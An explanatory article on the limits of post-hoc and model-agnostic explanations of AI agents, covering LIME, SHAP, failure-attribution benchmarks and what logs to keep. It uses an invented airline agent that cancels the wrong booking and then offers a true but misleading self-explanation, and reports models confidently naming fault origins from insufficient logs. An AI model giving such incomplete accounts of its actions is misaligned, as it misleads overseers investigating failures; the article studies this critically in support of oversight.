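# Limits of post-hoc, one-shot and model-agnostic explanations of AI agents

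## What these explanations are and what it means to rely on them

An explanation of an AI agent is an account of why the agent acted as it did. It may be a ranking of the facts that most influenced a choice, a simpler model that imitates the agent, or a few sentences of stated reasons. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model has been trained or has acted. Many are one-shot, meaning that the reader gets a single fixed account and cannot ask for more. Many come from model-agnostic methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model. Researchers developed most of these methods for systems that give one answer to one input, such as a program that sorts email into spam and not spam. An agent instead takes many actions in a row, some of which change things in the world. People who receive an explanation of an agent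 have to judge how far to rely on it.

### Agents and runs

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions and observes the result of each. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that each decision may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and the future states the agent predicts.

Some agents learn by reinforcement, or trial and error. In the standard setup, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), the agent receives a state at each step, represented by a list of features, and chooses an action. It then moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. Training searches for a policy, π, that maximizes the expected total reward. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each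 available action.

Other agents consist of a language model and a set of tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. The code that connects the model to the tools is called scaffolding. To act, the model writes a tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the scaffolding executes the call and returns the result.

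A run is one complete attempt at a task. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s_t is the agent's state at step t, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is the observation it gets back. If the agent uses a language model, the record of the run may also contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts. The record doesn't include the model's internals, meaning its weights and the activations it computes while running.

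The running example is an invented airline-service agent. Its setting comes from τ-bench, a test in which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents a simulated airline with 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations, which the agents accessed through a handful of tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists get_reservation_details and cancel_reservation among the tools. Under the written policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the test, the agent must list the details of any action that updates the booking database and wait for an explicit yes before taking it.

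Suppose a customer has two bookings to Denver, one in May and one in June, and asks the agent to cancel the June trip. The agent looks up both, reads back the June details, and gets the customer's confirmation, but then calls cancel_reservation with the identifier of the May booking. When a supervisor later asks why, the agent answers that the customer requested a cancellation and confirmed it, as the policy requires. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent cancelled the wrong booking. The agent may have fetched the May record last, so that its identifier was nearest to the tool call. A stray remark about May earlier in the conversation may have influenced the choice. Or the lookup tool may have returned the two records with their identifiers swapped, in which case the fault lies outside the model.

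Slips of this sort are common. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model label runs of the τ-bench airline tasks by an agent built on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. The labeling model flagged inconsistent state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These rates are for an older model, but a supervisor should still expect errors like losing track of which record is which.

### Three properties that come apart

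The opposite of a post-hoc explanation is one built into the model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts building an understandable model directly, such as a small decision tree, with adding another model to explain an existing one. "Post-hoc" can mean after training or after the action. Saulières uses it for any explanation generated after the agent's learning phase, even if the agent has not yet taken the action being explained, whereas a supervisor usually means after the action. Both usages share the important feature that one procedure produced the behaviour and another produced the explanation.

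That is also true of most self-explanations, a model's own statements of why it produced an output or took an action. When the airline agent answers the supervisor, the model generates new text from the record of the run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model explaining its earlier output has no access to the process that produced it. A model writes a chain of thought before acting, but this too may misdescribe what drove the action.

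Unlike an interactive explanation, a one-shot explanation does not let its recipient question, extend or test it over several exchanges. Interactive explanations are uncommon. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. In that analysis, interactive adaptation helped users make sense of a system more than any other approach did, but it was used the least.

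Model-agnostic methods don't read a model's internals. For agents, the outputs they use can be a whole record of behaviour. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn the trace of a long run into a structured report and a written explanation. Because their procedure uses only the trace, it fits agents of different designs.

These properties are distinct, but writers on the subject often conflate them. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces the model-agnostic approach as extracting post-hoc explanations from a black box, as if the two terms meant the same thing. Four familiar cases show how they differ.

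| Explanation | Post-hoc? | One-shot? | Inputs and outputs only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient saliency map | Yes | Yes | No, it needs the model's gradients |
| TalkToModel, a chatbot that queries a classifier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small decision tree | No, the tree is the model | No, a reader can trace any case through it | No, the reader inspects the tree itself |

LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behavior near a single input and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. The simple model is a surrogate, an imitation that people read in place of the original. Its weights are a feature attribution, a set of scores meant to show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A gradient saliency map also scores parts of the input, but it measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each part, which requires access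 to the network's internals.

TalkToModel (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) lets users ask questions in conversation about a classifier that works on tabular data. A user might ask how the diabetes predictions for patients over thirty would change if their body-mass index rose by ten. A language model translates the question into a formal query. The system then alters the data and reruns the classifier, without examining its internal workings, and uses a template to turn the result into a sentence.

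These properties are independent except that every model-agnostic explanation is also post-hoc, because a method that works only from inputs and outputs has to stand outside the model. The reverse does not hold, as the saliency map shows. Since the properties are otherwise independent, fixing one shortcoming may leave the others in place. TalkToModel lets people ask follow-up questions, but when they ask which features matter most, it uses scores from LIME or a version of SHAP, a related attribution method, by default. The decision tree is in the table because it is small; nobody can take in a tree with thousands of branches. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Researchers once gave that label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weigh some words more than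 others, but later work cast doubt on it.

All four cases can yield a local explanation, which concerns a single output rather than the model's behaviour in general. The supervisor's question about the cancellation is local. A useful answer might be a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have done if a stated part of the situation had been different. An example would be that the agent would have cancelled the June booking if it had fetched the June record last. One can often test a counterfactual about an agent by resampling, which means running the agent again many times from a chosen point, editing the record if necessary, and counting how often it acts the same way.

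### Where the methods came from and why they appeal

Baier and colleagues note that builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of earlier decades, long regarded the ability to justify a decision as essential for deployment. They trace the modern field's identity to a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Afroogh and colleagues date that programme to 2016 and say it made post-hoc methods mainstream, while designs with built-in transparency became an afterthought. The programme also led researchers to focus on neural-network classifiers and other systems that make a single decision, which is one reason methods for explaining sequences of actions lagged behind.

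Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. Afroogh and colleagues interpret the regulation as establishing a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions, and so making explanation a matter of compliance for companies.

Much of the appeal of these explanations is their convenience. A team can train whatever model performs best and add the explanation afterwards, without retraining the model or losing accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues add in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that a team can later switch to a better model without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and can compare two models on equal terms. Model-agnostic methods also work on closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect. An airline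 that rents such a model from its developer cannot compute a saliency map for it, but it can vary the inputs and see how the outputs change.

The methods also had real successes. One classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. The explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting", which has no bearing on religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

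The inventors of this approach acknowledged that local explanations of a complex model may be inconsistent with one another, and that a black box may be unacceptable where an exact explanation is required for legal or ethical reasons.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish the two, because many papers had measured one and drawn conclusions about the other.

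Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful explanation, one that correctly reflects how it reached that answer. If the airline agent did copy the identifier of the last record it fetched, then an explanation to that effect is faithful, and it is what a developer needs. The reply about the customer's confirmation is more reassuring but less informative.

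Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task or model.

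Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a surrogate that matched a black box completely would make the black box interpretable, so any surrogate people actually need is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an approximation must lose information, but they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and propose finding out for which models, tasks or kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough. The graded view suits the supervisor better, because an explanation can miss a great deal about a language model and still be right about why a particular identifier went into a tool call.

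### Relying on the agent and relying on its explanation

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its incorrect advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. *Show me the evidence* (2026) extends over-reliance to include letting an AI system make a decision it should not make, which is directly relevant to agents.

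People can rely on an explanation in the same sense, by acting as if it were true, which is separate from relying on the agent. The supervisor in the example knows the cancellation was wrong and reverses it, so they don't over-rely on the agent's action. If they accept the agent's explanation and file the case as a customer's mistake, they over-rely on the explanation, and the fault remains for the next customer.

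Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example of the opposite. A system highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct outputs and perform better. Their reliance on the system improves, but the highlighting gives them false beliefs about how it reached its outputs.

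Experiments with users show that a bad explanation can itself do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers deliberately varied whether an AI's explanations were correct. In one, people classified buildings by architectural style with AI support. Incorrect explanations lowered the joint performance of person and AI, and also left participants worse at the task when they later worked alone. They no longer had AI advice to follow by then, so they had evidently learned something false from the explanations. These experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, so they don't show how much harm a slightly wrong explanation does.

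### Four uses of the answer

What the supervisor needs from an explanation depends on its purpose. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists decision making, model development, knowledge discovery and audit among the purposes researchers have proposed. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that when a language model makes the decisions, the people affected may want to contest them. Four uses matter most for an agent like the airline's.

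One use of an explanation is to fix the agent, which requires finding a cause that recurs across runs and that a change can remove. If the order of the fetched records produces the error, the fix is to change how the scaffolding presents them. If the lookup tool swaps identifiers, retraining the model would not fix the error.

People also rely on explanations when deciding whether to approve an agent's next action. Here the explanation arrives before the harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their outputs, whereas agents can cause it directly, so the approval step may be the last point at which a person can intervene. The most useful check may be simply to compare the identifier in the proposed call with the booking the customer named. That would have prevented the error, and it doesn't require knowing how the model works.

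Someone investigating an incident has to establish what happened in one run and who or what was responsible. The log shows that the agent passed the May identifier to the tool, but the log alone doesn't show why. An investigator who takes the reason from the agent's own account is relying on an untested explanation.

Finally, the customer may contest the decision and ask for the May booking back. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can then be worse than none, because it leads the customer to dispute the wrong point, such as whether a confirmation took place, when the confirmation was for another flight. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a more serious case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

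## Deciding whether to explain one decision or a whole run

The supervisor wants to know why the agent cancelled the May booking. A feature attribution would explain that one output using the text in the model's input when it wrote the tool call. That works for a spam filter, whose entire input is the email. But at any step of a run, much of an agent's input consists of its own earlier outputs and the results of its earlier actions, so an error can enter long before the action that does the harm.

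### Tracing the wrong cancellation back

Suppose the airline agent keeps working notes, and the run goes as follows.

1. The agent looks up the June booking and then the May booking. Both records come back correct.
2. It writes a note about the trip to cancel. The note has the June dates but the May identifier.
3. It passes that identifier to a tool that calculates refunds. The tool correctly returns the refund for the May booking.
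4. It reads the June dates and the refund back to the customer, without the identifier, and the customer says yes.
5. It copies the identifier from the note into cancel_reservation, and the May trip disappears.

A feature attribution for step 5 would probably score the identifier in the note highest. That would be correct, because a different identifier would have led to a different call. But the supervisor would learn only that the agent cancelled the May booking because its note contained the May identifier. The decision worth explaining is at step 2, where the agent had two correct records and wrote a wrong note. An attribution for that step could be useful, for example by showing that the last record fetched had the most influence.

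This suggests choosing what to explain by working backward from the harmful action. An investigator first checks whether the information the agent acted on was correct. If it was, that decision is the one to explain. If it was already wrong, the investigator goes back to the step that produced it and checks again. If a tool returned wrong data, the search ends at the tool. The investigator needs a log and the true booking records, but not the model's internals.

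Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that explanation methods for static models work poorly on decisions that compound over time. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this compounding in runs of software-engineering and computer-use agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Software-engineering agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer-use agents, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of the increase may come from hard tasks, where errors would cluster even if one error did not cause the next.

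The most visible mistakes often resulted from earlier ones. Language models that classified the mistakes labelled only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid commands, as new errors, compared with 69% of reasoning faults. The end of the run also revealed little about the failure, since the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed runs.

Tracing a failed run backwards does not always lead to a single decision that caused the failure. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, because the failure built up over several weak decisions. Explaining those failures requires an account of the whole run.

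### One comparison of the two approaches

Chaduvula and colleagues set out to compare attribution for single predictions with diagnosis from the logs of whole runs. They concluded that log analysis can reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run and that attribution cannot, but their experiments support only a weaker conclusion.

They began with two classifiers that sort job postings into IT and non-IT jobs. They altered the inputs slightly and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how stable the ranking of influential words was. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.86 for a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of word frequencies, and 0.61 for a small neural network. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure as evidence that attribution is stable for single predictions, although a language model has more in common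 with the neural network. A stable method can also be unfaithful, since it can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

The agent logs came from 50 τ-bench airline tasks and 33 tasks in AssistantBench, which tests how well agents find information on the web. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read each log without being told the outcome and marked which of six rules the agent had broken. The rules were to follow the user's intent, keep to a plan, choose the right tool, call it correctly, track state consistently and recover from errors.

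On the airline tasks, the state-tracking label separated failures from successes best, flagging problems in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Some other labels were uninformative or misleading. GPT-5 flagged poor error recovery in 68% of both groups, and it flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). AssistantBench had only two successful runs, too few for a comparison.

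In the third experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict from the six labels whether an airline run had succeeded, then computed SHAP attribution values for that small model. The labels for intent, state tracking and tool correctness were the most influential. The authors concluded that attribution can rank what matters across many runs but cannot locate the fault in a single run.

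However, they applied SHAP to a model whose only input was six yes-or-no labels about a finished run, not to the agent itself. The labels didn't describe individual steps, so no method could have identified a faulty step from them. A fairer test would explain the agent's own behaviour, for instance by computing Shapley scores for its tools. The paper acknowledges that attribution at a single step can be informative if it comes with the agent's state and the actions available at that step.

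The labels are also post-hoc explanations, because a second model, GPT-5, read each log afterwards and judged what went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them subjective and that the results are mainly correlational. They report no comparison with errors marked by people. The rates therefore show that one label is correlated with failure, but not that GPT-5 identified the right fault.

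The published numbers are also inconsistent. The airline rates of 53% and 19% fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the table is right and three failures were counted as successes, the true rates could be 45% to 59% for failed runs and 11% to 21% for successful ones. Failed runs would still have the higher rate, but the sample is small. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 3% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, using the split of 19 failures and 31 successes. With six labels to compare, the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance rises to roughly 15%, if the labels are independent.

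The abstract also states that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". This is a relative difference. The success rate was 73.5% for runs without the flag and 37.5% for runs with it, a difference of 36 percentage points. "Reduces" is too strong, since a difficult task could cause both the inconsistent tracking and the failure.

A developer of an airline agent could still reasonably look at state tracking first. But the study does not show whether reading logs locates errors better than attribution does, because it had no independent record of where the errors were.

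### Finding the step that went wrong

Other researchers have built tests that supply such a record. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

"Responsible" is defined by a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from keeping all steps before t, replacing the action at step t with a correct one, and letting the rest proceed correctly. The error at t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, and the earliest decisive error counts as the cause. In the booking run, the wrong call at step 5 is decisive because the right identifier there would have saved the May trip. The note at step 2 is also decisive, and it counts as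 the cause because it came earlier.

The three experts applied this definition by reading and discussing the logs, without rerunning the systems. They spent about 84 hours on it, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Language models did badly at first. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do much better on the same data. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on TRAVERSE, their own set of runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The table gives each paper's best result for each kind of run.

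| Runs | Average steps | Exact step found | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 9 | 25.5% | GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, short | 9 | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long | 29 | 13.8% | OpenAI o1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, long | 29 | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues |
| TRAVERSE, science | 10 | 63.2% | GPT-5.5 | Rahman and colleagues |
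| TRAVERSE, software | 28 | 26.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rahman and colleagues |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | 33 | 32.3% | GPT-5.5 | Rahman and colleagues |

The 39.3% figure is imprecise because the test set was probably small. The published percentages are consistent with 28 long runs, in which case a single run would change the result by about 3.6 percentage points.

The length of a run remains the main difficulty. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps. The method found the right step in 52.7% of Who&When runs, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

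Finding the approximate location of a mistake can still save a person time. On software runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose models.

The models are also more reliable across many runs than on a single run. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their prompting methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite poor accuracy on individual logs. That may be enough for a developer deciding which component to repair, but not for an investigator who has to explain one cancellation.

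### When experts disagree about the cause

Some of the low scores may come from the tests. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step they thought had caused a failure, across 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another was happy for them to start by writing code.

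In and colleagues therefore argue that earlier tests marked reasonable answers as wrong. When the team instead scored models on how well they ranked steps by the number of expert votes, the models did far better than chance.

That explains part of the problem, but probably not all of it. Rahman and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Under it, two independent annotators agreed well on the first mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models still missed most of those mistakes on long runs.

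Answers also differ between models, which matters when researchers use models to produce the labels. *ReCast* (2026) used three leading models to identify the step at fault in each of 1,496 failed runs, and all three chose the same step in 766, about half.

The choice of definition can change the answer for the same run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assign a failure to a later checker if its job was to catch the error and it did not. If the airline had a component that compared identifiers before every cancellation, they would blame that component, whereas Zhang and colleagues would still blame the note. If the lookup tool had swapped the identifiers and the agent had no way to notice, the agent would have made no mistake by Rahman and colleagues' definition. Anyone who asks for "the cause" of a failed run should first say which definition they mean.

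### What to record so that a run can be explained later

Poor records also contribute to the difficulty. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the dataset's failures from such logs. They built their own set of 220 failures with complete records and tested the same method on full and partial versions. The method found the failing step 30% of the time with the full record and 17% with outputs alone. The gain is 13 percentage points; the 76% improvement the paper reports is again a relative figure. Rerunning the system from suspect steps added another three points.

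In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which logged fields matter most for finding where a fault began. They generated artificial faults similar to the wrong cancellation. One component selects a valid reference to the wrong record, a later step looks up the reference, and an update then succeeds on that record. Five models tried to find the origin of the fault while the researchers hid different fields.

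With the full log, the models found the exact origin of the failure between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With only basic fields such as event types, statuses, tool names and tool arguments, they still detected almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always chose the wrong update, which was the visible symptom, instead of the origin.

Hiding the content of the decision (which reference the component had selected) reduced every model's accuracy to zero. This result is less surprising given the design, because without that field the logs of two different faults are identical. Hiding the information that links references to records lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 points. The models scored high on full logs because the faults were simple. On real failures from Chen and colleagues' set, the same models scored only 10% to 24%.

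*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds the timing and status of each step and the decisions of guardrails, the automatic checks that can block an action. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, add plans and memory events. For the airline agent, a usable record would include:

- the full text the model received and produced at each step, including the airline's policy and any chain of thought;
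- every tool call, with its arguments, raw result, time and status;
- every note the agent wrote or read, and the record each item in it came from;
- the exact message the customer saw before saying yes, and any guardrail decision;
- the version and settings of the model, the tools and the scaffolding;
- the state of both bookings before and after the run.

In the example, the third item would quickly show whether the agent miscopied the May identifier or the tool returned it under the wrong dates. An ordinary log might show only that the note contained the identifier.

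Chaduvula and colleagues propose storing such evidence in a "Minimal Explanation Packet", which combines an explanation with the material behind it and the results of any checks, such as whether a rerun gives the same behaviour. Raza and colleagues develop the packet into a proposed audit record but leave testing to later work.

Even a detailed record may not be enough to identify a single cause. Zhu and Pu gave the models pairs of identical logs from runs with different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the logs contained little detail, no model named an origin. When the logs contained more detail, but still not enough to decide, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named an origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before naming an origin lowered the rate to 38.9%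 for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference for DeepSeek or Qwen.

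## Computing an explanation from inputs and outputs

Suppose the supervisor has traced the wrong cancellation to the note where the airline agent put the May identifier beside the June dates. Even without access to the model's internals, they can change the model's input text, rerun that step and see whether the note changes.

LIME and SHAP turn this kind of experiment into a score for each part of the input. Their formulas are exact but leave several choices to the user or the software, and different choices can produce different scores for the same model and input.

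### Choosing the output and the features

Both methods need the model's output to be a single number. A spam filter already gives one, the probability that an email is spam. An agent writes text, so someone has to choose a number to represent it. For the note, that could be the probability of the May identifier, the probability of the whole note, or the share of reruns in which the note contains that identifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this choice among the open problems in applying attribution to language models.

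The choice of which output to explain matters even for simple models. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied models that estimate a probability and then accept or reject a case. They computed Shapley values, the scores that SHAP is based on, for the probability, the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) and the final decision. The most important feature and the signs of some scores differed between the three.

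A reinforcement-learning agent's behavior can be explained by scoring how much each feature of the state affects its choice of action, or the reward it goes on to earn. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warns that considering only the choice of action leads to incorrect or incomplete conclusions about which features matter. For example, a robot might turn left at a fork when a lamp is red and right when it is green, though both paths are equally good. The lamp determines the action but has no effect on the reward. Exact scores of either kind require a lot of computation. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), each score is a sum over all subsets of features, and each term is an average over all the states the agent could be in.

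The features of a text could be words, sentences, messages or whole booking records. The user also has to decide whether the model's own earlier text can receive a score. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured the effect of that decision on 120 questions with Integrated Gradients, a method that does need the model's internals. When all the text could receive a score, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

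Nguyen describes someone debugging an invented fact in a summary. Most of the attribution falls on the words of the summary just before the invented fact, so the person concludes that the source document had little to do with it. But the source may have influenced those earlier words. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. It is easy to make with agents because they wrote so much of their input themselves. Nguyen recommends stating which output the attribution scores explain, what was held fixed and which features were eligible.

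### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to describe a model's behaviour near one input. It works as follows when the features are the messages and records the airline agent had read.

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of messages and records removed.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the chosen output number.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
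4. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, let f be the model, x the original input and z an altered copy. Let z′ be a list of ones and zeros recording which features the copy keeps. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The term Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations, in practice by limiting the number of features. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar to the original.

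Each step requires a choice by the user or the software: what to put in place of a removed part, how to measure distance, how wide to make the kernel and how many features to show. The kernel width alone can greatly change the explanation, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose we explain the output of the model f(x) = |x| at x = 0.5 by fitting a line to the points around it. For simplicity, we use only the points within a fixed distance of 0.5 and weight them equally. Within a distance of 0.5, the points run from 0 to 1, where f(x) = x, so the fitted line has slope 1. Within a distance of 2, the points run from −1.5 to 2.5. The output falls as x rises on the negative side, which flattens the line. Its slope is the covariance of x and |x| divided by the variance of x, or 0.490/1.333, which is about 0.37. Within a distance of 10, the slope is about 0.07.

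So the same method can indicate that x matters a lot or hardly at all, even though every slope is calculated correctly. A slope of 1 describes small changes around 0.5, while 0.37 is the slope of the best single line through a wider range. That line fits poorly, accounting for only about 40% of the variation in the output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit, which would give some warning here. They also acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

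The same thing happens with real data. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used LIME to explain how a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, classified a wine. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every score zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that a score can change sign, so a feature can support the output at one width and count against it at another. The paper still describes the default width as satisfactory, because it is large enough to avoid the range in which scores vanish or behave erratically. However, a wide neighbourhood also makes the explanation less local, which led to the slope of 0.37.

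### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb. They based SHAP on the Shapley value, a 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. The method adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

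For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores meet three conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no features known. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score does not fall.

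The uniqueness result takes v(S) as given. Most models can't run with part of their input missing, so the software has to fill in the missing values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that researchers do this in many ways and get very different scores, and argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

One option is to replace missing features with fixed baseline values. For example, f = x₁·x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output on its own, and whichever comes second raises it from 0 to 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₂ already has its final value, so x₁ produces the whole change in either order and the scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

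Both calculations use the same model, input and output, but they compare the input with different situations. Anyone who asks why the airline agent wrote the May identifier therefore also has to choose a comparison, such as a conversation without the May record or one in which the agent fetched the records in the opposite order.

Another option is to fill gaps with values from real data. The software can draw the missing values independently of the known ones, or draw only values that tend to occur with them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but offer the first as a shortcut. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data. Each is 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1/2 above average. SHAP credits the entire 1/2 to x₁ if the draws are independent, but 1/4 to each feature if the draws follow the correlation, because knowing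 x₂ then reveals x₁.

Sundararajan and Najmi examined a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten variables. The other seven all received non-zero scores when the calculation took correlations into account. Someone auditing a model for discrimination could wrongly conclude from such scores that it used a particular characteristic. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, which always gives unused variables a score of zero, though someone still has to choose the baseline.

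Averaging can also hide how features interact. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is ½·(5 − 0) + ½·(2 − 5) = 1. Curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, but a reader who sees the positive value might conclude that it would lower the score. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this and another small example, people's answers matched SHAP's much better than LIME's. People evidently find this way of sharing credit natural, but they can still misread the result.

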